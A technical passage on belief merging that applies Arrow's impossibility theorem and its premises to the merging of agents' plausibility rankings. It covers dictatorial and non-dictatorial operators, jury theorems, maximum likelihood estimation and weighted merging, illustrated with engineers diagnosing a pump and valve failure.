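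Doyle and Wellman conclude that the only remaining way to resolve conflicts is lexicographic priority. This agrees with the result for fusion operators, and for a similar reason, since Doyle and Wellman use the strong Pareto principle. But their formal definition of a dictator does not fit this conclusion. It requires the overall ranking to preserve all of the dictator's weak comparisons, including ties. Lexicographic priority breaks those ties, so it would count as non-dictatorial and be a counterexample to their theorem. Arrow's definition avoids the problem because it covers only strict preferences.

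The extension to partial rankings, which leave some models incomparable, has a more serious weakness. Its Pareto principle requires the overall ranking to adopt every strict preference that no criterion opposes. Suppose each of three criteria ranks just one pair of models. The first puts a above b, the second b above c, and the third c above a. No criterion opposes any of these preferences, so the overall ranking must adopt all three, which form a cycle. No transitive ranking can do this, with or without a dictator, so the impossibility in this case is not specifically about dictatorship.

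Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens developed the lexicographic rule further in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*. Their uniqueness theorem is more general than the result for fusion operators, because the priorities among the relations need not be linearly ordered. They show that two operations, "but" and "on the other hand", can express any arrangement of priorities. One version of the paper applies the approach to priorities among defaults.

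*Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007) gives a similar theorem for merging two plausibility orders, one for an agent's initial beliefs and one for a new event. The merging rule must satisfy a strong form of Independence and treat all worlds alike. When one source is indifferent, the other must decide. The result must always match one source's opinion, and a source that overrules the other once must always do so. Only the two lexicographic rules meet all these conditions, one giving priority to the initial beliefs and the other to the new event.

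The condition about overruling assumes most of what the merging theorem proves. In that theorem, if an agent prevails against everyone else on one pair, transitivity, Pareto and Independence give that agent power over all other pairs. The 2007 paper has only two sources and doesn't require the result to compare every pair, so it has to assume this consistency across pairs directly.

The paper also describes a more democratic rule, which gives both sources equal weight and leaves two worlds incomparable when the sources disagree about them. A slightly different set of conditions allows this one further rule if the result need not match either source's opinion. Ana ranks 10 above 11 and Carla ranks 11 above 10, so the rule would leave those two worlds incomparable. A basic operator cannot do this, because its group ranking compares any two worlds.

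## Whether the theorem's premises hold for beliefs

Arrow chose his conditions with preferences in mind, and the impossibility theorem for merging applies them to beliefs almost unchanged. We can avoid its conclusion only by rejecting Standard Domain, Pareto, Independence, or the postulates ESF3 and ESF4, which make the group ranking transitive.

Even Pareto, which looks like the safest premise, can be doubted for beliefs in a way that it can't for preferences. Suppose two engineers start out thinking that a failed pump is four times as likely as a stuck valve. They then run independent tests, and each gets a result that is three times as likely if the valve stuck. Each engineer alone still favours the pump, by 4 to 3, but the two results together favour the valve, by 9 to 4. A group that adopts the engineers' unanimous ranking therefore goes against their combined evidence. Merging operators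 cannot take this into account, because they receive only the engineers' rankings. Giving up Pareto would also achieve little while ESF6 and Independence remain, because together they imply it.

### Standard Domain

Standard Domain lets an agent rank any three worlds in any way. This premise is easy to defend if epistemic states are rankings, because each of the 75 rankings of four worlds gives consistent beliefs under every constraint.

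The condition still holds if we exclude most of these rankings. Hahn and colleagues study rankings that split over separate groups of atoms, so that an agent's view about one group does not depend on the facts about the other. For the plant, an agent with such a ranking compares 11 with 01 in the same way as 10 with 00, and 11 with 10 in the same way as 01 with 00. Only 17 of the 75 rankings meet this requirement, including Ana's and Carla's but not Ben's.

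These 17 still include every ranking of any three worlds. Among any three of the four worlds, one, the middle world, differs from one neighbour only in p and from the other only in q. The agent's views about the pump and the valve determine how the middle world compares with each neighbour, and the two views can occur in any combination. If both neighbours rank above the middle world, or both rank below it, the agent can order them freely.

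#### Bare belief bases

Standard Domain is harder to satisfy if agents supply only belief bases and the operator must assign a ranking to each. With two atoms, there are 15 belief bases, and Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez prove that Standard Domain fails for every basic operator that places exactly a base's models at the top of its ranking.

A simpler count than theirs proves this. There are four ways to choose three worlds, and each choice has nine rankings with a single world on top, so Standard Domain requires 36 patterns.

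| Models of the base | Number of bases | Patterns from each base, at most | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A base with one model can have a single top world in all four sets of three worlds. A base with two models has a single top world only in the two sets that contain exactly one of its models. If a base has three or four models, every set contains at least two of them, and these tie for the top. The 15 bases therefore cover at most 28 of the 36 patterns.

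Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez expected the result to extend to more than four worlds, but it already fails with three atoms, which give eight worlds. A counterexample can start from any fixed list of the eight worlds, with each base's models placed on top and the remaining worlds ranked as follows.

- If the base has one model, all the remaining worlds tie.
- If it has two models, the remaining worlds follow the list.
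- If it has three models, they follow the list in reverse.
- If it has four or more models, they all tie.

For any three worlds w, v and u, some base now gives each ranking that Standard Domain requires.

| Ranking | Models of a base that gives it |
|---|---|
| w = v = u | all eight worlds |
| w = v > u | w and v |
| w > v = u | w |
| w > v > u, if v comes before u in the list | w and one world other than v and u |
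| w > v > u, if u comes before v in the list | w and two worlds other than v and u |

The last row needs five worlds, so the construction works only with three or more atoms. Operators on bare belief bases can therefore satisfy Standard Domain, and those that also satisfy Pareto and Independence are dictatorial.

But the construction is hardly a sensible account of belief. If an agent whose beliefs have two models came to regard a third world as possible, it would reverse its ordering of all the worlds it still ruled out. More natural methods violate Standard Domain.

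#### Rankings based on distance

*On the semantics of merging* describes a common method that ranks worlds by their Hamming distance from a belief base. A world's distance is the smallest number of atoms whose truth values we must change to turn it into a model of the base. For Carla's base, q, this method gives her ranking, since 11 and 01 have distance 0 and the other two worlds have distance 1.

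This method violates Standard Domain whenever there are two or more atoms. Suppose worlds w and v differ in one atom. If w is k changes away from the nearest model, v is at most k + 1 changes away, and vice versa, so their distances differ by at most 1. Since distances are whole numbers, no third world can rank strictly between w and v, but Standard Domain requires that any third world can. Ben's ranking includes 10 > 01 > 11, and 10 and 11 differ in one atom, so no belief base produces his ranking by this method.

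An even simpler method ranks a base's models above all other worlds and makes no further distinctions. Adding up these rankings orders worlds by how many bases they satisfy. Everaere and colleagues call this the drastic merging operator. World 10 satisfies two of the engineers' bases, 11 and 01 satisfy one each, and 00 satisfies none, so the group believes that only the pump failed.

The drastic operator satisfies Pareto, Independence and all the postulates for fusion operators, and has no dictator. It satisfies Independence because w's lead over v is the number of agents who rank w > v minus the number who rank v > w. The only premise of the theorem that fails is Standard Domain, since a ranking with two levels cannot contain w > v > u.

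The drawback is that the group loses the agents' fallback beliefs. If an inspection establishes q, the group has no opinion about the pump, whatever Ana's and Ben's fallback beliefs are.

### Independence and strength of belief

The sum operator on full rankings satisfies Standard Domain and Pareto but violates Independence. Suppose two engineers each change where they rank world 11 but keep the other three worlds in the same order.

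| | First engineer | Second engineer | Sum for 10 | Sum for 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 > 11 > 01 > 00 | 01 > 10 > 11 > 00 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| After | 10 > 01 > 11 > 00 | 01 > 11 > 10 > 00 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

If the plant's log proves that exactly one part failed, that rules out 11 and leaves only 10 and 01. The group blames the pump before the change and the valve after it, even though neither engineer has changed their mind about which of these two worlds is more plausible. ESF3 and ESF4 do not prevent this reversal, because they apply when the constraint changes and the profile stays the same.

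Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on whether 11's position is evidence of how strongly the engineers favour one world over the other. Before the change, the first engineer places 11 between 10 and 01, so in that engineer's ranking the gap between 10 and 01 must be larger than the gap between 10 and 11. We can't infer from this whether either gap is larger than a gap in the second engineer's ranking.

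Counting steps makes sense if we also assume that each strict ranking of four worlds reflects four degrees of plausibility, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If we know only the ranking, the expected degrees are 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 from bottom to top. The expected gap between two worlds is then proportional to the number of steps between them, and the sum operator selects the world with the highest expected total. Under this assumption World 11 is relevant, but only because all the agents' degrees come from the same range.

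Counting steps also lets opinions on other subjects affect the result. Suppose one engineer ranks 10 > 01 > 11 = 00 and another ranks 01 > 10 > 11 = 00, so 10 and 01 tie with three points each. Now add a third atom for whether an alarm rang. The first engineer thinks it rang if only the pump failed, and neither engineer has any other opinion about it. This adds a level to the first engineer's ranking. The world in which only the pump failed and the alarm rang now scores 4, while the worlds in which only the valve stuck score 3, so the group blames the pump because of one engineer's opinion about the alarm.

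Independence also has a practical advantage when there are many worlds, and twenty atoms are enough to give 1,048,576. It lets a group compare two worlds by asking each agent only how it ranks those two, whereas the sum operator also requires the number of levels between them in every agent's ranking.

### Numerical ranks on a shared scale

Chopra and colleagues avoid Arrow's conclusion by letting agents express how implausible they find each world. Each agent gives every world a penalty, which is a whole number from 0 to an agreed maximum, with higher numbers for less plausible worlds. The operator combines the agents' penalties for each world into a group penalty, for example by taking their sum or maximum.

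Their framework keeps the Pareto condition but replaces Independence with a postulate, ∆1, under which the group's penalty for a world depends only on the penalties the agents assign to that world. Sum and maximum both satisfy ∆1, and neither has a dictator because both treat all agents alike.

Chopra and colleagues use the maximum to show how ∆1 differs from Independence.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Greatest penalties | Group |
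|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | v: 0, w: 1 | v: 2, w: 1 | v: 2, w: 1 | w > v |
| Second profile | v: 1, w: 2 | v: 1, w: 0 | v: 1, w: 2 | v > w |

In both profiles, agent 1 ranks v > w and agent 2 ranks w > v, but the group's ranking of v and w reverses from one profile to the other. This violates Independence, although no third world is involved. Chopra and colleagues argue that Independence is therefore stronger than the idea behind it, which is only that other options should be irrelevant.

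This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem. The theorem covers numerical states only because Independence prevents the group from using the sizes of the numbers, and ∆1 lets the group use them.

#### Why the scale must be shared

Numbers alone are not enough to avoid the theorem. Suppose we keep ∆1 but give each agent a private scale, as if some thermometers showed Celsius and others Fahrenheit. The group ranking should then stay the same when the zero point or unit of one agent's scale changes. Under this condition, ∆1 implies Independence.

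To prove this, take two profiles in which each agent orders w and v the same way in one as in the other. In both profiles, change each agent's penalty for every other world to that agent's penalty for w. By ∆1, this doesn't affect the group's comparison of w and v. Each agent now uses at most two numbers in each profile and assigns the larger one to the same world or worlds in both. Changing the zero point and unit of each agent's scale therefore turns the first profile into the second, so the group must compare w and v the same way in both.

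With at least three levels of penalty, agents can rank any three worlds in any way. Adding the Pareto condition then forces a dictator. To avoid a dictator, the operator must be able to compare the firmness of different agents' beliefs. Knowing that an agent holds one belief twice as firmly as another is not enough.

#### What the shared scale costs

Agents who did not start with a shared scale may be unable to convert their penalties to a common one. In an example from Chopra and colleagues, source A uses penalties of 0 and 1, while source B uses 0, 1 and 2. A common scale from 0 to 5 has six levels, so each of A's levels can cover three of them and each of B's can cover two. A world that B gave a penalty of 1 must receive either 2 or 3, and B may have no basis for choosing.

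The choice can change what the group believes. Suppose A gives v a penalty of 0 and w a penalty of 3 on the new scale, while B gives w a penalty of 0. If B gives v a penalty of 2, v has the smaller sum and the group believes that v is the actual world. If B gives v a penalty of 3, the two worlds tie and the group leaves both open.

Merging can also extend the scale. If five agents use penalties from 0 to 7, their sums can be as high as 35, so the group must convert its result before merging it with another agent's state. Taking the maximum instead of the sum keeps the result between 0 and 7.

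Converting rankings to numbers involves a similar choice. Hahn and colleagues note that infinitely many numerical functions may fit the same ranking, and they choose the one with the smallest numbers. This is equivalent to counting levels down from the top, which makes the position of world 11 matter again.

A shared scale may be necessary even when agents do not disagree. Suppose a pump specialist thinks the pump failed and has no view about the valve, while a valve specialist thinks the valve was fine and has no view about the pump. Together they should rank 10 (only the pump failed) first and 01 (only the valve failed) last. But 11 (both failed) would surprise only the valve specialist, and 00 (neither failed) only the pump specialist, so the order of these two worlds depends on which specialist would be more surprised.

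*On the semantics of merging* contains two measures that could give agents a common unit. The first, Hamming distance, counts the atoms on which two worlds differ, so one step means the same for every agent if all atoms are equally important. The second starts from a list of formulas that an agent has obtained independently. A world's penalty is how many fewer of these formulas it satisfies than the world that satisfies the most. The unit is one item of information, which is comparable across agents if all items are equally reliable.

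Beliefs have an advantage over preferences here, because we can check beliefs, but not preferences, against the facts. If an engineer has often assigned a penalty of 2 to possibilities, we can find out how many of them turned out to be true and compare the result with a colleague's record.

### Borda-style merging

Everaere and colleagues build operators that use only each agent's ordering of the worlds. A function assigns a ranking to every belief base, and the operator combines the rankings using one of two versions of the Borda count. One version adds up levels, and the other subtracts defeats from victories. Both satisfy all the older postulates IC0 to IC8 except the fairness postulate IC4.

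Their example has three atoms and three belief bases. The first base has the models 111 and 001, the second has 011 and 110, and the third has only 000. The distances between worlds give the atoms weights of 1, 3 and 6. The table gives the results for the three worlds that at least one method selects.

| World | Sum of weighted distances | Sum of levels from the top | Victories minus defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
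| 001 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 000 | 10 | 5 | −1 |
| 110 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Adding distances selects 001, adding levels selects both 000 and 110, and subtracting defeats from victories selects only 110. The first two methods select the lowest total and the third selects the highest.

The Borda-style operators do not need a numerical scale shared by the agents, but they introduce a common unit, either one level or one pairwise victory. They still violate Independence on full rankings. The two versions give the same result when there are no ties, so both reverse the order of 10 and 01 in the example of the two engineers who changed their minds about 11.

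Independence and Borda counting are compatible when every ranking has at most two levels, as it does under the drastic operator. Everaere and colleagues prove that the drastic operator is the only distance-based operator that gives the same results as its version based on victories and defeats. It is also the only operator satisfying IC0 to IC8 under which a belief base and its negation always cancel out, leaving the group with only the constraint.

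### Weaker group rankings

The remaining option is to require less of the group ranking. One proposal keeps transitivity for strict comparisons but not for ties. The group then believes whatever is true in every allowed world that has no other allowed world ranked above it. This rule satisfies ESF3 but can violate ESF4.

Gibbard's oligarchy result, from the discussion of nominators, shows how little this achieves. The propagation lemmas in the proof of the impossibility theorem still hold because they use transitivity only for strict comparisons, but the rest of the proof changes. It now uses the following profile, where D and D′ are decisive coalitions.

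| Agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of both D and D′ | w > v > u |
| Members of D′ only | v > u > w |
| Everyone else | u > w > v |

The group ranks w > v because all of D does, and v > u because all of D′ does, so it ranks w > u. Only the members of both coalitions rank w > u, and everyone else ranks u > w. By Pareto, the two coalitions must therefore have at least one member in common. By Independence and the lemmas, their common members form a decisive coalition. So there is one smallest decisive coalition, which every other decisive coalition contains, and its members are the oligarchs.

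Every oligarch has a veto. Suppose an oligarch k ranks w > v but the group ranks v > w. Let k rank w > u > v, and let everyone else rank u above both w and v, keeping their comparisons of w and v unchanged. The group ranks u > v by Pareto and still ranks v > w, so it ranks u > w. Only k ranks w > u, so everyone else would form a decisive coalition, which is impossible because every decisive coalition contains k.

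If the operator treats all agents alike, every agent is an oligarch and has a veto. One such rule ranks w > v exactly when no agent ranks v > w and at least one ranks w > v. If all combinations of rankings of four worlds are equally likely, this rule ranks one world in a given pair above the other about 39% of the time with three agents, but only about 1% with ten.

In the engineers' profile, this rule places 10 and 11 above 00 and leaves all other pairs unranked, so the group believes that at least one part failed. The rule violates ESF4 in the same way as the rule that gave Ana and Carla blocking power. If an inspection shows that the pump was fine, the group does not conclude that the valve stuck, even though this follows from its previous belief and the new information.

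A group can avoid both dictators and vetoes if even its strict comparisons need not be transitive, only free of cycles. Suppose there are five agents and four worlds, and the group ranks w > v whenever at least four agents do. A cycle would contain at most four comparisons, and at most one agent would fail to support each, so at least one of the five would support the whole cycle. This is impossible because no agent's ranking can contain a cycle.

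The same argument works for larger numbers only if there are more agents than worlds. With ten atoms there are 1,024 worlds, so this kind of threshold needs at least 1,025 agents to rule out cycles without giving every agent a veto.

#### Recording conflicts

Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann (2003), in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, keep transitivity but let the group record both w > v and v > w for two worlds w and v. Recording both marks a conflict, while recording neither means the group has no view about which world is more plausible. When the sources are equally reliable, the group collects all their strict comparisons and adds any others that transitivity requires.

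Ana and Ben both place 10 first but disagree about the rest. Their combined relation places 10 above the other three worlds and marks those three as in conflict with one another, so the pair believes that only the pump failed. If an inspection establishes q, the pair has no settled belief about the pump, but the relation shows that this is due to disagreement rather than a lack of opinions.

However, conflicts can spread. When Carla joins and ranks 11 and 01 above 10, all four worlds become part of one conflict. The group then records both 00 > 11 and 11 > 00, although no engineer ranks 00 above 11.

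If we treat worlds in conflict as equally plausible, the result is an ordinary group ranking. The theorem applies again, and the Pareto condition now fails. Suppose one agent ranks w > v > u and another ranks v > u > w. Both rank v > u, but the first agent's w > v and the second agent's u > w complete a cycle, so all three worlds tie.

#### Aggregating one agent's rankings

In *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation*, Chandler and Booth (2025) combine rankings that belong to a single agent. They study contraction, in which an agent gives up a belief without adopting its negation. The agent has to consider what it would believe if the belief were false, so its new ranking combines its current ranking with the one it would have after learning the negation.

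If we keep only the conditional beliefs that both rankings support, the resulting set may not correspond to any ranking, just as the group comparisons of oligarchs may not. Chandler and Booth fill the gaps with a method called rational closure, which treats every world as being as plausible as the shared conditional beliefs allow. This gives the same result as an aggregation rule they call Synchronous TeamQueue, which puts the top worlds of all the rankings in the first level, removes them, puts each ranking's top remaining worlds in the second level, and continues until no worlds are left.

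Applying this rule to Ana and Carla puts 10, 11 and 01 on the first level and 00 on the second. Filling the gaps can add beliefs that one of them rejects. For example, if the pump was fine, the combined ranking selects 01, which means the valve stuck, but Ana alone would conclude that it did not.

The rule satisfies Pareto, because a world cannot reach the top of any ranking until the worlds above it are removed. It also leaves a single ranking unchanged and treats all rankings alike, so by the impossibility theorem it must violate Independence. For example, it ties w with v if the rankings are w > v > u and v > w > u. If u moves to the top of the second ranking, the order of w and v within each ranking stays the same, but w and u now form the first level, so w ranks above v.

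The rule also violates ESF6. If one ranking has only w at the top and the other has both w and v, the rule still allows v, whereas ESF6 requires the beliefs to narrow to w. This suits contraction, which aims to open up possibilities, but it makes the rule a poor way to pool compatible information from several agents.

The method extends to giving up several beliefs at once by combining the rankings that would result from giving up each one separately. A dictator here would be one of those rankings. If the ranking for giving up A always prevailed, an agent trying to give up both A and B might still believe B. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (Chandler and Booth, 2025) uses the same family of rules for accepting several sentences at once. In one example, an agent learns that a circuit's adder and multiplier both work, then learns that the multiplier does not. The agent should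 still believe that the adder works, but may lose this belief if it treats the original information as a single conjunction.

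## Why dictatorial operators are rejected, and when one source should decide

Every way of avoiding a dictator has a drawback, such as losing the agents' fallback beliefs or needing a shared scale. Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on what is wrong with letting one agent's beliefs prevail. The usual objections are that it is unfair to the other agents and wastes what they know. The second objection can fail when one source is much more reliable than the rest.

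### Postulates that exclude dictators

The older framework of Konieczny and Pino Pérez contains three postulates that conflict with dictatorship. Here K₁ and K₂ are belief bases.

- IC3 (anonymity): if two profiles contain equivalent belief bases, in whatever order, and the constraints are equivalent, then the results are equivalent.
- IC4 (fairness): if K₁ and K₂ both entail the constraint, the result of merging them is consistent with K₁ exactly when it is consistent with K₂.
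- Maj (majority): for any two groups, there is a number n such that merging the first group with n copies of the second gives a result that entails what the second group believes on its own.

An anonymous operator cannot have a dictator, by the same argument that showed the sum operator has none. If Carla is a dictator and contradicts Ana, the result must entail one belief before they swap states and the contrary belief afterwards, but anonymity requires the same result both times.

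This argument uses ESF6 to ensure that merging any one engineer's belief alone returns that belief. Without ESF6, an operator that gives every profile the same group ranking would be anonymous, but ESF-D would count it as dictatorial. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez weakened IC3 to ESF2 so that their framework would allow a dictator.

A dictatorial operator violates fairness whenever the dictator and another agent contradict each other, as happened with Ben and Carla under the lexicographic operator. The result entails the dictator's beliefs, so it is inconsistent with the other agent's.

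IC4 applies only to pairs of agents, but together with ESF6 and ESF7 it also rules out dictators in larger groups. Suppose Carla is a dictator among the three engineers but not in the pair of Ben and Carla. Then in some profile she ranks w above v while the pair ranks v at least as high as w. We can give Ana a state whose only top world is v. Ana and the pair now both rank v at least as high as w, so by ESF7 the three engineers together do too, which contradicts Carla's dictatorship. A dictator in a larger group is therefore a dictator in every pair she belongs to, which IC4 forbids.

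Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez drop IC4 partly because of the example of the travellers Anne and Bob, and partly because they find it too specific, since the only operators known to satisfy it are defined by distances. Neither reason supports dictatorship. Anonymity excludes dictators but still allows the sum operator on rankings, which IC4 rules out.

The majority postulate fails because no number of dissenters can outweigh a dictator. If Carla is the dictator and her beliefs conflict with Ana's, we can add a hundred engineers who share Ana's state, and the result will still entail what Carla believes. This assumes that Carla remains the dictator, which in the earlier examples means that the newcomers come before her in the order. If they came after her, one of them would become the dictator, and Ana's view would prevail because the new dictator shared it, not because most of the group did.

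This postulate also rules out some operators that have no dictator. The leximax operator lists each world's penalties from greatest to smallest and compares two worlds at the first place where their lists differ. Ana gives 01 a penalty of 3, while neither she nor Carla gives 10 a penalty above 1. So Ana's view that 10 is more plausible than 01 prevails over any number of engineers who share Carla's ranking. But Ana is not a dictator, because two such engineers are enough to place 11 above 10, contrary to her ranking. Konieczny and Pino Pérez class leximax as an arbitration operator, one designed to satisfy each individual as far as possible.

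ESF1 to ESF8 allow the lexicographic operator, so a framework that uses named agents has to add a condition such as anonymity to exclude dictators.

### The consensus postulate

A stronger demand is that the group never contradict any of its members. In *On Consensus in Belief Merging*, Schwind and Marquis (2018) consider agents who accept the merged beliefs only if they refine the agents' own beliefs without calling them into question. Their consensus postulate requires the merged beliefs to be consistent with every belief base that is consistent with the constraint. A dictatorial operator violates it whenever another agent holds a contrary belief that the constraint allows.

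The consensus postulate implies IC4, but it excludes more than dictatorial operators. Schwind and Marquis prove that no operator can satisfy it together with IC2 and IC6, the older versions of ESF6 and ESF8. Suppose the constraint allows only 10 and 11, Ana believes 10, and Carla believes 11. Consensus requires the pair to leave both worlds open. Now suppose a third engineer joins them who also believes 11. By IC2, this engineer alone would select only 11. The pair's result also includes 11, so by IC6 the three together must select only 11. But consensus still requires them to leave 10 open for Ana.

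The postulate also conflicts with IC2 and the majority postulate together, for a similar reason. Schwind and Marquis keep IC2, which lets compatible agents pool their beliefs, and give up IC6.

Even then, consensus operators that satisfy IC0 and IC8 yield very little information when agents disagree, because they leave open every world that satisfies some maximal set of compatible belief bases. For the engineers, the maximal sets are Ana's and Ben's bases together and Carla's base alone. The group must therefore leave worlds 10, 11 and 01 open, so it can believe at most that some part failed.

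Giving up IC8 as well allows stronger conclusions. One family of operators discards a world only if another world is at least as close to every belief base and closer to at least one. The Hamming distances from the worlds to the engineers' belief bases are as follows:

| World | Ana | Ben | Carla | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 01 | 2 | 2 | 0 | no, 11 is better |
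| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no, 10 is better |

The group concludes that the pump failed and has no opinion about the valve. All three engineers can accept this, and Carla learns something about the pump. But if fifty more engineers agreed with Ana and Ben, the group would still have no opinion about the valve. This method suits a negotiation with stubborn partners better than an investigation, where fifty independent opinions are evidence.

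### Accuracy when sources are equally reliable

Suppose each engineer independently answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time. A majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, because all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time. A majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If one engineer is the dictator, the group's answer is right 60% of the time regardless of its size.

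This is an instance of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a jury are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. List and Goodin showed that with more than two options, the chance that the most popular answer is right also approaches 1, even if each member is right less than half the time, provided each is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one.

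Belief merging needs a further generalisation because an agent may leave several worlds open. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis provide one in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*. They distinguish the synthesis view, on which merging aims to find the beliefs that best represent the group, from the epistemic view, on which it aims to find the actual world.

Everaere and colleagues count an agent as reliable if the actual world is more likely to be among its models than any particular false world is. It isn't enough for the actual world to usually be among the agent's models, because an agent who rules out no worlds always meets that standard. If the agents are reliable, independent and have the same probabilities, then as more agents are added, the actual world eventually satisfies more belief bases than any other world.

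The proof uses the law of large numbers. Let p be the probability that an agent's models include the actual world, and q the highest such probability for any false world. As the number of agents grows, the share of belief bases that the actual world satisfies approaches p, while each false world's share approaches a value no higher than q. Since p is greater than q, the actual world eventually satisfies more belief bases than any false world does. The drastic operator selects the worlds that satisfy the most belief bases, so it then selects only the actual world.

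Everaere and colleagues turn this into a truth-tracking postulate. Under the conditions just described, the probability that the group selects only the actual world must approach 1. A dictatorial operator violates this postulate unless the dictator's models always include the actual world. The merged beliefs entail the dictator's, so the group can select the actual world only if the dictator considers it possible, which has probability p regardless of the group's size.

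A non-dictatorial operator can still fail to track the truth. The operator that adds up Hamming distances satisfies IC0 to IC8 and the majority postulate, but Everaere and colleagues show that it fails the new postulate. Suppose both parts failed, so 11 is the actual world. Each engineer reports 11 with probability 34%, and 01 and 00 with probability 33% each. The actual world is the most common report, but about two thirds of the engineers say that the pump was fine. In a large enough group, adding distances therefore almost always selects 01.

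Everaere and colleagues also simulated the drastic operator to see how many agents it needs to identify the actual world. They generated 1,000 profiles for each group size. With seven atoms (128 worlds) and p at 90%, it did so more than 90% of the time with these numbers of agents.

| Chance that an agent includes a given false world | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 40 |
| 80% | 230 |
| 85% | 800 |

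In the first case, a strong dictator would leave about 77 of the 128 worlds open on average. The drastic operator can find the actual world because different agents include different false worlds.

Such results concern very large groups. In *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis ask instead which operator gives the best estimate of the actual world from a fixed profile. They treat each belief base as a noisy report about that world, and look for operators that always select the worlds under which the reports are most probable.

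In one noise model, each agent misclassifies each world with the same probability below one half, either by excluding the actual world or by including a false one. To compare two worlds, we can ignore every base that contains both or neither. Each remaining base makes the world it contains more likely by the same factor, so the most likely worlds are those that satisfy the most bases. The drastic operator selects these worlds, so it is the best estimator for this kind of noise.

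Adding Hamming distances works well when agents make errors about individual atoms. If each agent reports one world, and each atom in the report is wrong independently with the same probability below one half, the most likely world is the one with the fewest mismatched atoms in total. Everaere and colleagues extend this claim to bases with several models, but in their proof they count only the model nearest to each world. Suppose a single agent believes that the two parts did not both fail. Adding distances ranks 10, 01 and 00 equally, but under their noise model 00 is the most likely, because it differs from each of the other two by only one atom.

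In their experiments with ten atoms and little noise, about 30 agents were enough for each operator to identify the actual world more than 90% of the time under its corresponding noise model. Both noise models treat all agents alike, so swapping two agents' beliefs never changes which worlds are most likely. When sources are equally reliable, accuracy therefore supports anonymity and rules out a dictator.

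### When one source is better than the rest

Sources often differ in reliability. Suppose Carla is right 90% of the time, and Ana and Ben 60% each. The majority is right when Carla and at least one colleague are right (75.6%) or when Carla is wrong and both colleagues are right (3.6%), for a total of 79.2%. Majority voting is therefore less accurate than following Carla alone (90%), because two weak sources can overrule a strong one.

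The best rule weights each source by the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the source is right.

| Probability of being right | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |

If both answers are equally likely beforehand and errors are independent, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by the voter's odds of being right. The group should choose the answer whose supporters' odds have the larger product. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, state the rule using logarithms, which turn the products into sums. *Are two better than one* attributes the rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and to Shapley and Grofman (1984). Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, extends the result to other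 inputs, such as degrees of belief, and derives it from an axiom that needs no prior probabilities.

One source should decide alone whenever its weight exceeds the sum of all the others. Carla's weight of 2.20 exceeds Ana's and Ben's combined 0.81. Anyone who is right more than about 69% of the time should overrule two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. In a group of three, majority voting is the better rule only if every pair of members outweighs the third.

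Carla should also overrule up to five colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. Six could outweigh her only if they all disagreed with her, since their combined odds would then be 11.4 against her 9. Following them in that case would raise the group's accuracy from 90% to just 90.1%.

Large differences in ability may be common. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) finds that, under some assumptions about how expertise varies, following the best member is far more likely to be the optimal rule than majority voting is, especially in large panels. But in many groups the optimal rule is a weighted vote that differs from both, so following the best member isn't necessarily optimal in most groups.

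Dependence between sources can also favour following one of them. If Ben always copies Ana, and each of the three engineers is right 60% of the time, the majority always agrees with Ana and is also right only 60% of the time. The majority can even do worse than a single engineer. Suppose all three are right together 40% of the time, and exactly one is right the other 60%, with each equally likely to be that one. Each engineer is then right 60% of the time, but the majority only 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, even as an approximation.

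Letting a single source decide makes sense only if the group knows who that source is and the same source is best on every question the group may face. A pump specialist and a valve specialist might each deserve to decide questions about their own part. The comparison of 10 with 00 concerns only the pump, and the comparison of 10 with 11 concerns only the valve. If each specialist always prevailed on the comparison about their part, then under Standard Domain, Pareto and Independence the propagation lemmas would imply that both are dictators, which is impossible when they disagree. A group that wants to follow different experts on different topics must therefore give up one of these three premises, most naturally Independence.

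### Weighted and prioritised merging

The log-odds weights also apply to belief bases. Suppose agents misclassify worlds as in the first noise model above, but each agent has its own error rate e. If each agent's base has the weight ln((1 − e)/e), the most likely worlds are those whose supporting bases have the greatest total weight.

If Carla's error rate is 10% and Ana's and Ben's are 40%, worlds 11 and 01 each score 2.20, while 10 scores 0.81, so the group should believe that the valve stuck. In every profile, each world Carla considers possible beats each world she excludes, because her weight exceeds the others' total. A single agent's ranking has only two levels here, possible and excluded, so weighting the three engineers for accuracy makes Carla meet the definition of a dictator among them.

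This example also shows that a maximum likelihood estimator is guaranteed to satisfy IC3 only when the agents are equally noisy. If Carla and Ana exchange belief bases but keep their error rates, the most likely worlds change. Everaere and colleagues state the result without this condition, for any noise model.

*Weighted Merging of Propositional Belief Bases*, by Everaere and colleagues, adapts the older postulates to agents with different weights. Each agent is a belief base with a positive number as its weight. Anonymity still holds between agents with the same beliefs and the same weight, and the fairness postulate applies only when the two weights are equal. Four new postulates govern how the weights affect merging.

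- WIC9: if the result entails an agent's beliefs, it still does when that agent's weight increases.
- WIC10: changing an agent's weight does not affect which of the agent's own models the group selects, as long as it selects some of them both before and after the change.
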